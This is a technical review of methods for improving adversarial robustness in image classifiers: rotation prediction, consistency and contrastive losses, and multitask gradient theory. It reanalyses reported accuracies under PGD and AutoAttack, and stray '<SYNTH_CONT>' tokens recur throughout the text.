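In the single-run comparison, the baseline had a robust accuracy of 44.69% and T5 had 48.11%. Over ten runs of each, the difference was 46.88 − 46.00 = 0.88 points. With the standard deviations in the table, the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79^2}{10} + \frac{0.54^2}{10}} \approx 0.30$$

The gain is therefore almost three times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. It is probably real, but only about a quarter as large as first estimated. Even this estimate may be slightly too high, since T5 was the most robust of the five variants in the table that use the rotation loss. The standard error also covers only differences between training runs. Every network was tested on the same images, and a new test set would add some uncertainty.

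The single baseline run was 1.31 points below the ten-run average and the single T5 run was 1.23 points above it, which together account for all of the extra 2.54 points. The difference between one baseline run and one T5 run should have a standard deviation of about 0.96 points, so an excess this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred pairs.

Luck may not be the whole explanation. The researchers may have kept an especially good T5 run while tuning the method, or changed the training setup before the repeated runs. In their pretraining experiment, another single run of the baseline reached only 44.01%, which is also unusually low compared with the ten repeated runs. A change in setup would explain both low baselines.

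The same baseline also made T3 look less harmful than it was. With λ = 0.5, a single run of T3 was only 0.18 points less robust than the single baseline run, but its ten-run average was 2.41 points below the baseline's.

Variation between runs can be much larger for other measures of robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, which requires a proof that no adversarial example exists near an input. The standard deviation of certified robustness across ten random seeds was 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary accuracy of ResNet-50s on ImageNet in an earlier study. In the Los Alamos runs, robust accuracy under PGD varied far less, but still by about as much as the gain the runs were meant to measure.

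### Jigsaws, other networks and other data

The remaining experiments reuse the single runs, so their gains should be treated with the same caution. With a jigsaw task in place of rotation, robust accuracy was 47.57% instead of 48.11%, and clean accuracy was 83.90% instead of 84.61%. Kucer and colleagues conclude that rotation is not special, though they find jigsaw slightly worse. The robust accuracies differ by about the standard deviation of a single T5 run, so another seed could easily reverse the order.

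The reviewers asked whether the 2019 result depended on rotation. The comparison suggests that a network doesn't specifically need to learn which way up objects are. However, both tasks involve the spatial layout of the image, so the comparison doesn't show whether an unrelated task would work.

The gains on other networks and on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, were mostly about two points:

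| Network and dataset | Clean, T0 → T5 (%) | Robust at 8/255, T0 → T5 (%) | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 76.84 → 75.87 | 43.58 → 44.35 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.46 → 84.61 | 44.69 → 48.11 | 3.42 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 86.04 → 86.03 | 45.83 → 47.94 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 84.85 → 82.97 | 46.00 → 48.10 | 2.10 |
| Wide ResNet 40-2, CIFAR-10 | 83.56 → 83.01 | 46.43 → 48.42 | 1.99 |
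| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.99 → 60.09 | 24.20 → 26.01 | 1.81 |

All six differences have the same sign, which supports a small positive effect. Their sizes are less informative, because whatever inflated the ResNet-18 result may have inflated the others.

Los Alamos used the same network as Hendrycks and colleagues, a Wide ResNet 40-2, but the gain from rotation prediction was about a third as large. A different network can't explain the smaller gain, although differences in training could. The Los Alamos baseline scored 1.6 points higher than the 2019 baseline, and the network trained with rotation prediction scored 2.0 points lower than its 2019 counterpart.

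On images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, the pattern resembles that for clean images. Average accuracy was 78.36% for the baseline, 80.23% for T3, 79.15% for T4 and 76.52% for T5. When the attack also perturbed the corrupted images, T5 raised accuracy from 32.20% to 36.22%. These differences are large compared with the ten-run results on uncorrupted images, and these figures probably come from the single runs too.

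Pretraining did not improve robust accuracy once rotation prediction was part of adversarial training. T5 reached 48.11% from random weights, 47.37% after adversarial pretraining with ℓ2 perturbations, and 47.16% after pretraining with ℓ∞ perturbations. These results give no sign that the gains from pretraining and joint training are additive, but each comes from a single run, and the one without pretraining looks unusually good.

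Like Chen and colleagues, Kucer and colleagues do report a benefit from pretraining when plain adversarial training follows. But only the ℓ2 version improved, from 44.01% to 45.91%, while the ℓ∞ version fell to 43.70%. The ten-run average without pretraining is 46.00%, so the ℓ2 gain may come from a baseline that happened to be low.

### The disagreement with the 2019 ablation

Hendrycks and colleagues found that training performed "similarly" when the attack ignored the rotation head, whereas Kucer and colleagues conclude that attacking both losses plays a vital role. (The 2022 version credits the contrary finding to Chen and colleagues, but the 2021 version names the 2019 study, where the ablation actually appears.)

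They may not disagree about the effect of the attack. At Los Alamos, attacking both losses instead of one added 0.65 points, and "similarly" could easily cover a difference of that size in an experiment reported without numbers. The results for the rotation loss alone are harder to reconcile. If the 2019 ablation is right, the rotation loss produces most of a 5.6-point gain, but in T4 it produces 0.23 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.30.

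The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Hendrycks and colleagues perturb the upright photograph before rotating it, so the rotation head trains on adversarially perturbed images even when the attack doesn't use the rotation loss. In T4, the copy may contain only random noise. In their full attack, the rotation loss also affects the image that the classifier trains on, whereas T5 attacks the two images separately.

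They also predict all four rotations of each photograph at every step. Kucer and colleagues use one random rotation, so the rotation head gets a quarter as many examples, and about a quarter of those are not rotated. A stronger rotation signal could explain a larger gain. The simplest test would be to run T5 with all four copies, but the study doesn't report such a run.

Kucer and colleagues also average the rotation loss over the batch during the attack, a step they say the 2019 method omits. They report that averaging gave consistently better results. The improvement is hard to explain in T5, since dividing a loss by a constant doesn't change the sign of its gradient. Averaging could matter when both losses act on the same image, because it would change their relative weight. Redgrave (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*,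 found that reducing the loss over a batch to a single value can weaken the attack as batches get larger.

The Los Alamos study shows that adding rotation prediction to adversarial training doesn't reliably produce a gain as large as the one reported in 2019. It can't show that the 2019 result was wrong, because no one has isolated the effect of any of these differences.

### Checkpoints and attacks

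The Los Alamos group measured robust accuracy only with 20-step PGD and reported no AutoAttack results. A gain of 0.88 points is small enough that a stronger attack could remove it, as AutoAttack removed the gains from two of the additions that Gonçalves and colleagues tested.

Kucer and colleagues also chose each network's checkpoint by clean accuracy on 7,500 held-out training images. They trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate every 40, so this rule probably favoured late checkpoints that had already lost robustness through overfitting.

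*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. At the end of plain adversarial training, a closely related network, a PreAct-ResNet-18, had 45.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD. An earlier checkpoint, chosen for its accuracy under ten-step PGD, reached 52.82%. Under AutoAttack, the final checkpoint scored 40.43% and the earlier one 47.63%. The earlier checkpoint's clean accuracy was only 1.14 points lower.

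The Los Alamos baseline of 46.00% is close to Tack and colleagues' fully trained result. They trained for twice as many epochs, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the choice of checkpoint made almost nine times as much difference in their experiment as T5 did at Los Alamos. Rotation prediction may only have slowed the late decline in robustness, in which case choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy could shrink or eliminate the remaining gain.

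## Contrastive and consistency losses added to supervised adversarial training

Tack and colleagues measured the late decline in robustness in order to prevent it. Their method makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and adds a loss that penalizes the network for giving them different predictions. At the end of training, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.43% to 48.57%. At each network's best checkpoint, the gain shrinks from 8.14 points to 1.42, and some of that comes from stronger data augmentation rather than from the loss.

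### Matching views or telling them apart

A consistency loss takes two random alterations of an image, $v_1(x)$ and $v_2(x)$, and penalizes the difference between the network's outputs:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = D\left(f(v_1(x)),\, f(v_2(x))\right)$$

Here $D$ is some measure of difference between two outputs. The comparison needs no class label, and *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) calls its version of the idea self-supervised learning.

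Rotation prediction rewards features that differ between angles, while a consistency loss rewards features that stay the same. If a network's features were identical at all four angles, the consistency loss would be zero, but a rotation head could only guess, for a cross-entropy loss of about 1.39. The same transformation can be used for either purpose. The jigsaw task trains a network to identify how an image's patches were shuffled, whereas *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains the network to make the same prediction before and after shuffling.

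One network can meet both demands. If the consistency loss applies only to the class probabilities, the shared layers can keep information about the angle while the class head ignores it. A contrastive loss acts on the features directly, which makes it harder for the shared layers to keep that information.

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small perturbations, and a consistency loss extends this invariance to other changes. Ignoring framing and colour is useful because test photographs vary in both, but ignoring orientation mostly isn't. This is consistent with the drop in robust accuracy that Kucer and colleagues saw when they used 90-degree rotations as augmentation.

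A network can also minimize a consistency loss without learning to classify anything, for example by giving each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every image. The classification loss prevents this, as do contrastive losses, which push the representations of different images apart. Rotation prediction doesn't have this problem, because a constant output can't identify the angle.

### Matching predictions on two attacked views

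The loss of Tack and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} L_{\text{class}}(T_i(x)+\delta_i,\, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\left(\hat f(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,\hat f(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\right)$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are random augmentations and λ is usually 1. Ten-step PGD finds a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each view, using only the classification loss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 0.69. The hat means that the logits are divided by a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities.

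Suppose the network gives one attacked view of a dog probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for horse, and the other view 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.09 before sharpening and 0.30 after. Adversarially trained networks tend to have low confidence, which would keep this loss small without sharpening.

Tack and colleagues argue that predictions on attacked images are worth matching because they carry information about the image beyond its label. In 77.45% of successful attacks, the network's wrong answer was the class it had rated the most likely wrong one for the clean image. For example, when a dog looks a little like a cat, the network usually classifies it as a cat under attack. The loss trains the network to preserve this resemblance when the crop or colour changes.

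The next table shows results for a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. Tack and colleagues assumed they had no validation set, so they apparently chose this checkpoint using the test images, which slightly inflates the results of both methods.

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
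| Adversarial | Final | 84.57 | 45.04 | 40.43 |
| Adversarial, with consistency | Final | 86.45 | 56.51 | 48.57 |
| Adversarial | Best | 83.43 | 52.82 | 47.63 |
| Adversarial, with consistency | Best | 85.25 | 57.53 | 49.05 |

Over five random seeds, AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training averaged 40.71% without the method and 48.87% with it, with standard deviations below 0.3, so the large gain is not due to chance. Extra computation doesn't explain it either. Attacking two views doubles the computation per epoch, but halving the number of epochs lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points.

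The method almost eliminates robust overfitting, which is useful to anyone who can't set aside labelled images to choose a checkpoint. Its benefit over a well-chosen checkpoint is much smaller, and this holds across the paper's other baselines. MART, listed in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

| Baseline | Network and dataset | AutoAttack gain, final (points) | AutoAttack gain, best (points) |
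|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.14 | 1.42 |
| TRADES | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.36 | −0.31 |
| MART | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.45 | 2.21 |
| Adversarial | Wide ResNet 34-10, CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 2.84 |
| TRADES | Wide ResNet 34-10, CIFAR-10 | 5.77 | 0.09 |
| MART | Wide ResNet 34-10, CIFAR-10 | 7.45 | 2.71 |
| Adversarial | PreAct-ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.70 | 0.14 |
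| Adversarial | PreAct-ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 6.06 | 0.87 |

The average gain is 5.7 points at the final checkpoint and 1.2 at the best one. With TRADES, the gain at the best checkpoint is about zero on both networks. TRADES already has a consistency penalty, so the two methods may partly have the same effect, as seemed likely for TRADES and rotation prediction.

The method also raised clean accuracy in nearly every comparison, by 1.8 points in the first table at the best checkpoint, which makes it more attractive than its AutoAttack gains alone would. Adversarial weight perturbation, a regularizer that also attacks the network's weights during training, scored a point higher than this method under AutoAttack at the final checkpoint (49.60%) but six points lower on clean images (80.34%).

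PGD overstates the gains. At the best checkpoint, the method gained 4.71 points under 20-step PGD but only 1.42 under AutoAttack. A small change to the loss can even raise accuracy under PGD while lowering it under AutoAttack. When Tack and colleagues added consistency to TRADES using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure of difference, accuracy rose from 50.83% to 53.58% under 100-step PGD but fell from 46.32% to 43.25% under AutoAttack. That network's average confidence on clean images was only 0.37, compared with more than 0.56 for the others, and Tack and colleagues suspect that this made it vulnerable to AutoAttack.

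### The loss or the augmentation

The baselines above used random crops and horizontal flips. The consistency networks used AutoAugment, a much more varied set of alterations that an automated search selected, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. The comparison therefore changes the loss and the augmentation together. Tack and colleagues separated them in an ablation, measured at the final checkpoint:

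| Training | 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial, with crops and flips | 44.86 |
| Cutout added | 49.95 |
| AutoAugment added | 55.18 |
| Consistency loss added | 56.38 |

Augmentation produced 10.32 points of the 11.52-point gain (90%), and the loss produced the other 1.20. Each figure comes from one run, but the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.3 points for both plain adversarial training and the full method, so the loss probably did contribute.

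Augmentation improved PGD accuracy more than early stopping did. The final AutoAugment network was 2.5 points better than the plain network's best checkpoint, which reached 52.67%. The full method reached 57.39% at its best checkpoint, so the loss added at most 2.2 points. The paper gives no AutoAttack score for adversarial training with AutoAugment alone, so it is unknown how much of the 1.42-point AutoAttack gain came from augmentation and how much from the loss.

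The TRADES experiments do include AutoAttack scores for augmentation alone, and these are less favourable to the loss. At the final checkpoint, TRADES scored 46.32% with crops and flips, 46.03% with AutoAugment, and 47.68% with AutoAugment and the consistency loss, so the loss added 1.65 points. But training with crops and flips for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment afterwards reached 48.50% without the consistency loss. Plain TRADES scored higher than all of these at its best checkpoint, with 49.32%.

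The ablations also show that it matters which images the attack changes. With AutoAugment in every run, the results were:

| Added loss | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| Consistency between two clean views | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| Consistency between two attacked views | 86.45 | 56.38 |

Attacking only one of the two views gave 53.20% accuracy under PGD, about the same as attacking neither. Matching clean views improved clean accuracy but lowered robustness, as a clean rotated copy did in Kucer and colleagues' experiments.

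### Contrasting classes in the feature space

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare features instead of predictions, and they use the class labels to decide which images belong together. For an image $i$ with features $z_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j,z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_k,z_i)/\tau)}$$

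In the basic version, $P_i$ contains the image's own adversarial copy and the clean and adversarial versions of every other image of the same class in the batch. Images of other classes appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away. A second copy of the loss uses the adversarial image as the anchor. At the paper's temperature of τ = 0.07, raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its exponential term by about four, so the most similar images strongly affect the loss.

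This task is only partly self-supervised. A network can match a photograph with its own adversarial copy without labels, but it needs labels to group photographs of two different dogs. The method adds no crops or colour changes and takes the adversarial example that training already uses as the second view, so stronger augmentation can't explain its gains.

A batch of 128 images gives each image about 26 matching views and 229 non-matching ones. Bui and colleagues got better results by keeping only the views that the network currently assigns to the same class as the image. If the network misclassifies a dog as a cat, the loss pulls the dog toward other dogs classified as cats and pushes it away from real cats and other animals classified as cats. Pushing the dog away from a shark would help little, because the network already distinguishes them. At the end of training, this rule kept about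 11 matching and 14 non-matching views per image.

The full method also includes a term that penalizes differences between the predictions for the clean and adversarial versions of an image, much like the penalty in TRADES. The next table shows the effect of this term separately from that of the contrastive loss. The PGD attack has 250 steps.

| Network | Added to adversarial training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
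|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Nothing | 78.8 | 48.1 | 36.1 |
| | Contrastive loss | 80.1 | 46.5 | 34.7 |
| | Prediction matching | 75.4 | 53.0 | 40.0 |
| | Both | 76.4 | 52.7 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Nothing | 82.75 | 52.95 | 48.81 |
| | Contrastive loss | 85.02 | 53.40 | 50.31 |
| | Prediction matching | 83.73 | 53.00 | 49.39 |
| | Both | 84.54 | 54.29 | 49.66 |
| Wide ResNet 34-10 | Nothing | 84.93 | 55.04 | 51.12 |
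| | Contrastive loss | 87.70 | 54.05 | 52.80 |
| | Prediction matching | 85.96 | 54.76 | 51.87 |
| | Both | 87.12 | 55.93 | 52.53 |

On ResNet-20, a much smaller network than ResNet-18, the contrastive loss alone lowered robustness, and larger weights on it lowered robustness further. An earlier version of the paper by Bui and colleagues still reports that the loss clearly helps as part of the combined method. It compares that method with a prediction-matching network that scored 50.6% under PGD and 38.2% under AutoAttack. The final version shows that this network used a matching weight of 1, whereas the default is 2. If the combined network used the default, the right comparison is the one in the table, where adding the contrastive loss raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.9 but lowered PGD accuracy by 0.3. The AutoAttack scores for ResNet-20 come from only 1,000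 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The results are better on the larger networks. The contrastive loss alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.50 points on ResNet-18 and 1.68 on the Wide ResNet, and raised clean accuracy by more than two points on both. Unusually, PGD understated the gain. On the Wide ResNet, accuracy fell by a point under PGD but rose under AutoAttack.

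The change of sign between ResNet-20 and the larger networks may come from how clean images were used in training. On ResNet-20, the classification loss covered both clean and adversarial images. For the larger networks, Bui and colleagues dropped the clean part, so only the contrastive term used clean images. Some of the improvement in clean accuracy could come simply from training on them. The table doesn't include a control that tests this by replacing the contrastive term with an ordinary classification loss on clean images. The optimizer and the rule for selecting pairs also differed, so it is hard to single out one cause.

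The training settings don't specify how checkpoints were chosen. However, the ResNet-18 baseline of 48.81% is close to the 47.63% that Tack and colleagues measured at their best checkpoint and far above their final 40.43%. The baseline doesn't look badly overfitted, so the 1.5-point gain is more credible than a similar gain over a weak baseline. The gain still comes from only one reported run of each method.

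Bui and colleagues explain the method with a ratio: the average distance between features of the same class, divided by the average distance between features of different classes. A lower ratio should mean that an attacker has further to go. On ResNet-20, the four methods they compared do fall in the predicted order:

| Method | Distance ratio | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 48.1 |
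| An earlier compactness method from the same group | 0.63 | 51.5 |
| Contrastive loss and prediction matching | 0.49 | 52.7 |
| The same, with selected pairs | 0.48 | 53.7 |

However, the gains aren't proportional to the changes in the ratio. The earlier method gained 3.4 points while barely changing the ratio, and the large drop from 0.63 to 0.49 came with only 1.2 more points. Tighter classes may help, but most of the improvement over plain adversarial training seems to come from something else.

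### Blending two attacked views

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Alignment* that a robust network should give an image and its adversarial version the same label without perceiving them as the same. Its internal representation should change along with the pixels. In their ideal network, half of a perturbation moves the features of every layer exactly half as far as the full perturbation does. This requirement falls between ignoring a change and having to identify it, as a rotation head must.

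Their loss blends two attacked views of the same photograph, $\dot{x}'$ and $\ddot{x}'$, and compares the prediction for the blend with a blend of the predictions for the clean views:

$$\ell\left(f(\mu \dot{x}' + (1-\mu)\ddot{x}'),\; \mu f(\dot{x}) + (1-\mu) f(\ddot{x})\right)$$

If the network assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one clean view and 0.7 for the other, it should assign 0.8 for an equal blend of their attacked versions. The method also uses weaker perturbations on training images that lie very close to the decision boundary. In preliminary experiments, changing the perturbation size for those images hardly affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy.

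Wang and colleagues also reran Tack and colleagues' method. The table gives averages over three CIFAR-10 runs, using each run's most accurate checkpoint under ten-step PGD.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 82.92 | 50.34 | 46.74 |
| | Tack and colleagues | 83.42 | 51.68 | 47.72 |
| | Wang and colleagues | 83.69 | 53.50 | 47.94 |
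| Wide ResNet 28-10 | Adversarial | 87.49 | 54.37 | 50.96 |
| | Tack and colleagues | 86.90 | 54.41 | 50.83 |
| | Wang and colleagues | 87.54 | 57.64 | 51.76 |

In this rerun, the older consistency loss gained 0.98 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and nothing on the Wide ResNet. The ResNet-18 gain is fairly close to the original 1.42 points, but Tack and colleagues reported a gain of 2.84 points on a somewhat different Wide ResNet.

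The new method gained 1.20 and 0.80 points over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, compared with more than three points under PGD. On ResNet-18 it beat the older consistency loss by 1.82 points under PGD but only 0.22 under AutoAttack, which is about one standard error. Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger form of adversarial training that averages the network's weights over time. On a PreAct-ResNet-18, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65% and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%.

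These scores come from using the blending loss and the weaker perturbations together, so they don't show how much either contributes. They also don't directly test the argument about representations, because the ideal concerns every layer of the network and the loss constrains only its final predictions.

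## Why an extra task might help: gradient theory and Guided Adversarial Training

The explanations so far for why an auxiliary task might help depend on the task. Rotation prediction might teach shape, for instance, and a consistency loss teaches a network to ignore cropping and colour changes. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued more generally that the gradients of several losses partly cancel out, so attacking them all together does less damage. This holds for an attacker who wants to fool every task, but robust accuracy measures attacks on the classifier alone.

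Guided Adversarial Training, a 2023 method that builds on the same theory, reportedly reached 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its network also learned a task made from the class labels. With rotation as the only extra task, accuracy under AutoAttack was 13 points lower than with no extra task.

### Averaging the gradients of several tasks

The argument starts from a result in Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about $\partial_x L \cdot \delta$, so the most damage an attacker can do is

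$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} |L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \approx \epsilon\,\|\partial_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

When a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited to ε, the best attack moves along the gradient, and the damage is ε times the gradient's length. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example. This linear approximation is exact only for infinitely small perturbations, but average gradient size closely tracked vulnerability in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments.

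Mao and colleagues apply this to the average loss of $M$ tasks. If $r_i$ is the gradient of task $i$'s loss with respect to the pixels, the average loss has the gradient $R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i$, and its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{j<i}\mathbb{E}[r_i\cdot r_j]\right)$$

Suppose every gradient has a mean squared length of $\sigma^2$ and every pair has a mean product of $\rho\sigma^2$. There are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so

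$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|R\|^2} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

The theorem has the same form, with a separate covariance for each pair instead of a single ρ. For unrelated tasks, ρ is 0 and the damage falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so four tasks halve it. At ρ = 0.5, four tasks only reduce it to 79% of its original size, and adding more can't bring it below 71%.

The theorem assumes a small attack, equal task weights, gradients of the same typical size for every task, and gradients that average to zero over the data. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that the network has converged. But convergence makes the gradient with respect to the network's weights small, and the theorem uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, which can stay large. The error matters little because the derivation also works with the mean products used above.

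Equal gradient size matters more. In the researchers' measurements, the joint gradient shrank as they added tasks, except when they added depth estimation. They suspect that depth estimation produces large gradients because its outputs span a large range.

### An attacker who ignores the second task

Suppose the classification loss and the rotation loss have perpendicular gradients of length 1. An attacker who wants to raise both has to move diagonally between them, which raises each loss by only 0.71ε. This is the reduction in the theorem. An attacker who wants only to cause a misclassification moves along the classification gradient and raises that loss by the full ε, as if the rotation head didn't exist.

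Training on a second task also changes the shared layers, which could shrink the classification gradient itself. But the theorem takes the gradients as given, so it gives no reason to expect this shrinkage.

The reduction also depends on dividing by $M$. If the losses are summed instead of averaged, the two perpendicular gradients combine to a length of 1.41, and adding the second task increases the total damage.

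The argument fits systems where an attacker must fool several outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, looks for attacks by checking whether an object detector and a model that outlines each object agree. It also describes the benefits of multitask learning for robustness as "quite well-explored". A classifier trained with an auxiliary rotation loss gets no protection from having a second output, because it doesn't use the rotation head at test time.

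There is theory about a single target task, but it covers a setting closer to pretraining than to an auxiliary loss. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* bounds the robust error on a new task when a linear predictor uses features learned through adversarial training on labelled source tasks. Diverse source tasks help when the new task has little data.

### Experiments with attacks on one task

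Mao and colleagues recognized that an attack aimed at one task is more effective against that task, and they tested such attacks separately. Their evidence on single-task attacks, the case that matters here, is therefore experimental.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes, they trained networks to label every pixel as road, car and so on, with or without depth estimation and image reconstruction as extra tasks. The score, out of 100, measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. At an ε of 4/255, 100 steps of PGD cut the single-task network's score from 48.58 to 10.15, while a multitask network scored 11.22 under the same attack. Both networks mostly failed, so the gain is small in practical terms.

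A larger experiment used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with many kinds of labels, and paired each of 11 main tasks with each of the other ten. When a 50-step PGD attack targeted only the main task, 90 of the 110 pairs did better than the single-task network, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%.

That count overstates the evidence somewhat. For each pair, they tried two weights on the auxiliary loss and kept the one with the better robust score. If the auxiliary task had no effect, the better of two attempts would still beat a single baseline run about two thirds of the time, or in 73 of 110 cases. The pairs also aren't independent, because ten of them share each baseline. Four main tasks improved with every auxiliary task, which could mean that almost any auxiliary task helps them or that their baseline runs scored low by chance.

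The most relevant experiment added the extra tasks to adversarial training on Cityscapes. Under Houdini, an attack aimed directly at the overlap score, the results were:

| Tasks | Overlap score under Houdini |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | 17.05 |
| Segmentation and depth | 19.45 |
| Segmentation and reconstruction | 17.36 |
| All three | 19.16 |

Reconstruction, the only one of these tasks whose targets come from the image itself, added just 0.31 points, while depth estimation, which needs separate measurements, added 2.40. Some of the gain may also come from extra training. As printed, the algorithm updates the weights twice per batch, first after attacking the main task and again after attacking all the tasks together, while the single-task network gets one update.

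### Task weights and stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues challenged how far these results generalize. They trained 935 multitask networks on Taskonomy without adversarial training. They measured relative vulnerability, which is the increase in error under attack divided by the error on clean images, so a value of 2 means the attack triples the error.

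The earlier findings held under ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks extra tasks didn't reliably help, whether the attack targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable at attack budgets above 4/255 and in larger networks. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multitask networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

The difference between the norms may be due to attack strength. The paper gives ε = 8/255 for both. Changing all 196,608 values in a 256 × 256 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length about 443 times that limit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scale ε by this factor to make the two norms comparable. Without the scaling, the ℓ2 test used tiny perturbations, for which the first-order theory should work best.

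Ghamizi and colleagues propose that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task raises first-order vulnerability by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\mathbb{E}\|r_{N+1}\| + \max_{i \le N}\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|\right)$$

This is a loose upper limit. For two unrelated tasks with gradients of length 1, it allows vulnerability to increase by 2ε, although averaging the losses would lower it by 0.29ε. The measurements are better support. Enabling the tasks of a trained network one at a time often raised vulnerability, mostly when the task enabled was segmentation.

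Tuning the task weights made PGD less effective without making the network more robust. With equal weights, adding depth estimation raised the relative vulnerability of segmentation under PGD from 0.82 to 0.86. With weights already tuned for Taskonomy, adding it lowered the figure to 0.52. Under Auto-PGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack, the equally weighted network scored 0.91 and the tuned one 0.92, both slightly worse than segmentation alone at 0.89.

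A stronger attack could reverse the sign of the effect. The next table shows relative vulnerability, with equal task weights, for detecting occlusion edges, the outlines where one object hides another.

| Tasks | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Edges alone | 22.57 | 81.77 |
| With segmentation | 12.93 | 135.4 |
| With depth along the viewing axis | 19.29 | 171.8 |
| With straight-line depth | 18.44 | 159.7 |
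| With surface normals | 15.16 | 138.8 |

All four partner tasks seem to help under PGD, but they all hurt under Auto-PGD. These values are noisy. A second edge-only network, which the paper lists among the tuned ones even though a single task leaves nothing to balance, scored 68.06 instead of the first one's 81.77. The increases to 135 and above are still much larger than that difference.

Other tasks kept their gains under Auto-PGD. Predicting surface normals, the direction each surface faces, had a relative vulnerability of 19.02 alone and between 12.99 and 17.76 with each of the four partner tasks. A second task can help against a single-task attack, but neither theory reliably predicts which task will help, and PGD alone isn't a good enough test to find out.

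### The two-task theorem

Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, returned to the idea with adversarial training. GAT stands for Guided Adversarial Training. (*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) uses the same name for a different method.)

Their theorem covers an attack on two tasks with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta L] \propto \sqrt{1 + \frac{2\alpha_1\alpha_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\partial_x L_1, \partial_x L_2)}{\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2}}$$

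Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of task $i$'s gradient. With equal weights and unit variances, the expression reduces to $\sqrt{1 + c}$, where $c$ is the covariance, so it is lowest when the gradients are opposed.

The proportionality omits a factor of $\sqrt{\alpha_1^2\sigma_1^2 + \alpha_2^2\sigma_2^2}$, which the proof treats as a constant. This factor changes when the weights change or a second task is added. The last two columns below include it, on a scale where an attack on the first task alone does damage of 1.

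| Covariance | Theorem as stated | Losses added | Losses averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
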